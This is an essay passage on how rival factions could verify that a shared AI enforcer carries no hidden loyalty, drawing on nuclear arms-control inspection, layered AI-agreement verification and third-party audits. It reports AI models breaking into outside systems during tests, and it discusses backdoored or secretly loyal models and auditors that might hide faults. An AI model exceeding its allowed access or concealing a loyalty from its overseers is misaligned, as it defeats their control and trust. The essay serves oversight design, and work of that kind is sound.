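People who find this too strict say the farmer doesn't need to do the checking, because the Highlands' engineers can do it and would want to catch the Port cheating. Defendants who know no chemistry already hire chemists to challenge the prosecution's evidence, and political parties send observers to watch the vote count.

An expert's finding is most convincing when it goes against the expert's own side. The farmer learns nothing from a report by the Port's engineers if they would call the enforcer neutral whatever they found. But if the Highlands' engineers, who are still angry about the wardens, examine it and find no bias, everyone gains some evidence that it is neutral, including people in the Port.

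But rivals don't always have a reason to expose a fault. If the Delta's engineers find a phrase that gets any payroll past the enforcer, publishing it would close the loophole, while keeping quiet would let the Delta use it. They will readily report a loyalty to the Port, which only hurts them, but not a weakness they can exploit.

Rivals also have reasons to raise false alarms, so an accusation is useful only if others can test it. A hash that doesn't match, or a training step that comes out differently, is easy to test because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the calculation. A claim that the enforcer's activations look suspicious is much harder to settle because rival experts can reasonably interpret them differently. Rival experts are therefore a good safeguard for the enforcer's identity and provenance, but a weaker one for its disposition.

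### A box that either side might have rigged

Arms control negotiators have worked on a similar problem for decades. Inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the host country can't let them measure it freely because the radiation would reveal the design. The usual proposal is an "information barrier", a box of electronics that takes the full measurement and shows only a green or a red light. The host fears that the box stores the measurement, and the inspectors fear that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green. Authentication is the process by which the inspectors satisfy themselves that equipment the host has handled works as it should.

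Both sides can build the verification device together. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002. Britain and Norway began developing one jointly in 2007, so that engineers from both countries knew every part.

Another is random selection, as in Chaum's warehouse of chips. The host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspectors roll dice to choose one for use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged one box, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it and a 90% chance of dismantling it. If the host rigged two or more, they are certain to dismantle at least one. The host therefore has at most a 10% chance of getting a rigged box into use undetected, provided that the inspectors can recognise one when they open it. They must also dismantle the nine before using the tenth, because the host won't let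 a box leave once it has measured a warhead.

A third approach is to use parts that nobody had a reason to rig. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a detector built around the 6502, a processor used in 1970s home computers. The chip's designers could not have foreseen that it would be used to measure warheads, and it is simple enough that hobbyists have mapped its transistors.

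States have mostly relied on simpler equipment, such as the neutron detectors that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used to tell permitted Soviet missiles from banned ones. No treaty has yet depended on an information barrier to count warheads. The engineering is encouraging, but it has not been tested in practice against anyone determined to cheat.

Joint construction and random selection would work for the enforcer's chips, but random selection doesn't work for its weights, because every copy is identical and dismantling nine shows no more than dismantling one. For the weights, a better choice is a part made before anyone had a motive to tamper with it. If the factions replay only the post-training of an existing open model, they could pick one that its developer published before the war. Nobody would have planted a loyalty to a governor who had not yet taken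 office, although the developer could have left a general backdoor to sell later. The model would also be some years out of date.

### Six layers

The same thinking now extends to agreements about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six ways states could check one another's large-scale use of AI chips. The paper calls these layers and presents them as largely independent, so a state that cheated would have to evade all of them. The table applies the layers to the foreign company that trains the enforcer.

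| Layer | What it might reveal about the company |
|---|---|
| security features inside the chips | which files the chips loaded |
| taps on the cables between chips | traffic that doesn't fit the declared training |
| power meters and other sensors | computing that the company didn't declare |
| whistleblowers | an instruction to favour the Port |
| interviews with staff | accounts that contradict each other |
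| the factions' intelligence services | a payment from the Port |

If each of the six layers missed a secret change three times in ten and the failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times. But the failures might well be related. For example, a company that shared the secret with only four loyal engineers could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

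Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They want rival states to vet the taps and sensors thoroughly and to require several parties' approval before anyone uses the equipment for enforcement. They also limit the scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A short round of post-training on far fewer chips could teach the enforcer to favour the Port, so the factions would need to replay that stage too.

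The layers that rely on people need the least new technology, but they work only if staff can talk safely. Suppose an engineer at the foreign company notices something odd in the enforcer's training data and tells the auditors, and the company then dismisses her. The company says she broke confidentiality rules that apply to everyone, while she says it punished her for reporting the problem and that talking to the auditors was part of her job.

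If the company dismissed an employee after she spoke to the auditors, it would hold the records that would show who was right. Whatever those records showed, her colleagues would probably hesitate to talk to the auditors themselves. The factions' contract should therefore name the auditors staff may speak to and specify what staff may show them, and it should send any dispute about a dismissal to someone other than the company.

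### When the auditor has to be trusted

Instead of relying on their own engineers, the factions could hire an outside auditor that all three accept. The work that METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, did with Anthropic in 2026 shows how that might work. METR is willing to criticise companies that give it access. In May METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. An October entry in METR's *Updates* describes three weeks of testing in which one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The terms of access have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic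 could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Under the new terms, Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories of information, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

For its largest review, which ran from August to October, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information. The review was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not about neutrality, but the factions might be offered a similar arrangement. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the review, interviewed about fifteen employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The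 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR was open about the redactions, but much of the case for METR's conclusion rests on evidence that outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

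The public still learned something it would not have learned otherwise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said it was plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

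Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would usually have to step aside. METR's record of criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a company that can end the arrangement has some influence over METR even if it never does so.

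Attackers also target auditors. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. For the Port, breaking into the auditor's computers and altering the tests might be easier than corrupting the company.

### Loyalties that nobody looks for

A government auditor has a different weakness, because every American institution now able to evaluate leading models belongs to the executive branch, as Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out. Those agencies have good reasons to check whether a model is loyal to a foreign state or to its developer, but none to check whether it is loyal to the executive. The executive could also encourage such loyalty, since it awards contracts, licenses chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. A company hoping for quick approval might even build in that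 loyalty without being asked.

Banerjee and Aarne take secret loyalties seriously, yet they would have intelligence agencies, NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the defence research agencies look for them. All of these agencies answer to the president, a conflict of interest that is easy to miss. Dillingham and colleagues would have Congress set up its own technical team, with independent researchers auditing public models in the meantime. That would remove this conflict but introduce a smaller one, since the majority in Congress sometimes belongs to the president's party.

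Companies that appoint their own overseers have the same problem. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, recalls that Facebook spent more than $200 million on an Oversight Board, but that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

The factions can use their conflicts of interest by having each auditor test for the loyalties it most wants to find. Auditors from the Delta and the Highlands would test for loyalty to the Port, and those from the Port and the Highlands would test for loyalty to the Delta. All three would test for loyalty to the company. The agency in the Port could take part, but the other factions would not rely on it to test for a bias towards the Port. This arrangement fails if two factions share a principal, such as a neighbour who is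 paying both.

### Who can pay

Rival experts protect a faction only if it can afford them. The eleven-day replay of Open-1B on 80 rented H100 chips would cost about $42,000 at two dollars an hour per chip, which the Highlands could afford. For a model with 1,700 times as many weights, the cost would be about $70 million if it grew in proportion, roughly what METR raised in funding commitments over six months of 2026. The Port, which holds the customs house, might pay that easily, but the Highlands would have to give up something else.

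The inequality matters less for checks that produce a proof. If replaying a training step doesn't reproduce the recorded result, one honest checker can prove it to everybody, so the Highlands benefits from every step the Delta has the resources to replay. The inequality matters more for audits, where a richer faction can run ten times as many tests, publish the results that suit it and withhold the rest.

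The common treasury could give each faction the same audit budget and let it choose its own experts. The money would have to be deposited abroad several years in advance, or whoever controlled the treasury could end the audits by delaying a payment. The factions should also agree on how much checking they can afford before they choose an enforcer. A smaller model that all three can replay may be a better enforcer for this country than a stronger one that only the Port can check.

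### Machines as auditors

An AI auditor could narrow the gap, because the Highlands might run thousands of copies for less than the cost of a small team of experts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an AI can review. The company had found that its models broke into outside systems during tests that mistakenly left them connected to the internet. To look for other cases, it automatically scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious.

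An earlier search used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR. The agent may have read everything it was given carefully, but it wasn't given that set, and the omission came to light because an outsider had asked for the records.

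It also matters who made the auditor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of Claude models. That review may catch mistakes, but a hidden loyalty in the model could also affect it. The Highlands would face the same difficulty if it bought its auditor from the company that built the enforcer, and an auditor from another company might still share many of the enforcer's blind spots.

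The Highlands can still use an auditor it doesn't trust, as long as people can check the faults it reports. If an AI auditor reads 10,000 case records and finds two rulings that contradict each other, a lawyer can read both and see whether it is right. A clean report from such an auditor isn't reassuring on its own, because a disloyal auditor would also report finding nothing. The Highlands can get some idea of how far to rely on a clean report by planting contradictions in twenty records, mixing them with a hundred genuine ones, and counting how many the auditor finds. Some of the planted contradictions should favour the Port, because otherwise an auditor that hides only the faults that help its principal could pass.

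### A failed check that everyone sees

Suppose the checks work and show that the enforcer is biased towards the Port. The Delta and the Highlands can force a replacement if both tell their banks to stop acting on its rulings, and each would then gain 2 units of advantage. If only one does so, the enforcer freezes that faction's accounts, and the faction loses 3. If neither acts, nothing changes. A faction that thinks the other will act with probability p can expect to gain by acting only if 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), so p must be above 60%.

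Suppose that each faction audits in private, and that each audit has an independent 50% chance of catching the bias. The Highlands' engineers find it, but as far as they know, the chance that the Delta has found it too is only 50%, so the Highlands does nothing. The Delta reasons in the same way. A quarter of the time, both factions have proof of the bias and both go on obeying the enforcer. If either had published a proof that the other could check, both would have known, and known that the other knew, and each could have acted safely. The political scientist Michael Chwe makes this point about public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001), noting that people who watch an event together also see one another watching.

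The audience has to include more than the engineers. Stanger argues that a small group of experts could develop restraint over nuclear weapons, but that AI affects nearly everyone, so the public needs the habit of catching these systems when they fail. In this country, bank clerks would have to refuse the enforcer's orders, and they are more likely to do so if they have all seen it fail the test on television than if a minister telephones them.

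A public result must also be one that neither side could have faked. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for seismometers that would be placed on a rival's territory to detect nuclear tests. If only the monitoring state held the key that signed the readings, the host could not forge readings to hide a test, but the monitor could forge readings of an explosion, and outsiders would not know whom to believe. The solution is to require signatures that neither state can produce alone. The factions could likewise each sign the list of questions before a test and the answers as they come out.

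The factions need to agree in advance on what happens if the enforcer fails a test, because the faction that benefits from the bias will dismiss a failed test as noise. If the factions have agreed to allow two changed rulings in 300 name swaps, a third should trigger the consequence without a vote.

- If a hash or a re-run doesn't match, the enforcer stops at once, and the panel of human judges takes over.
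- If a name-swapping test goes over the limit, the enforcer's rulings become provisional until a second test with new cases.
- If auditors report suspicious activity inside the model but can't show a biased ruling, the factions pay for another audit by a different team.
- If the company or the agency refuses access, the factions treat the refusal as a failed check.

Baker and colleagues mention a precedent for the last rule in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate. Without this rule, the easiest way to pass an audit would be to prevent it. The first rule lets the agency stop the enforcer by deliberately causing a mismatch just before a ruling that the Port expects to lose, so the panel should decide pending cases without delay.

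Publishing all the evidence immediately would reveal a loophole before it was repaired, as the notice period for updates does. The auditors could instead announce the failure immediately, publish a cryptographic commitment to their evidence, show the evidence to all three factions' engineers, and release it to everyone after the repair. The public would have to wait for the details, but nobody could alter them in the meantime without detection.

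### Finding out whether borrowed trust is enough

Whether citizens can rely on their own side's experts depends partly on how people behave, which a trial could help test. Researchers would recruit three groups that distrust each other, such as supporters of rival political parties, and build forty small enforcers, twenty of them with a hidden loyalty to one of the groups. Each group's experts would examine all forty and publish their verdicts. Ordinary members of each group, shown only those verdicts, would then say which enforcers they would agree to live under.

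If members of all three groups mostly gave the same, correct answers, the German standard would be stricter than an enforcer needs. If experts tended to clear the enforcers that favoured their own side, or if members ignored a rival's verdict even when it came with a proof, then only checks that citizens can do themselves would keep the peace. The result might well differ between a mismatched hash and a disputed audit, so the researchers should test them separately. The test must include clean enforcers, because otherwise a group of experts that reported a problem every time would get a perfect score.
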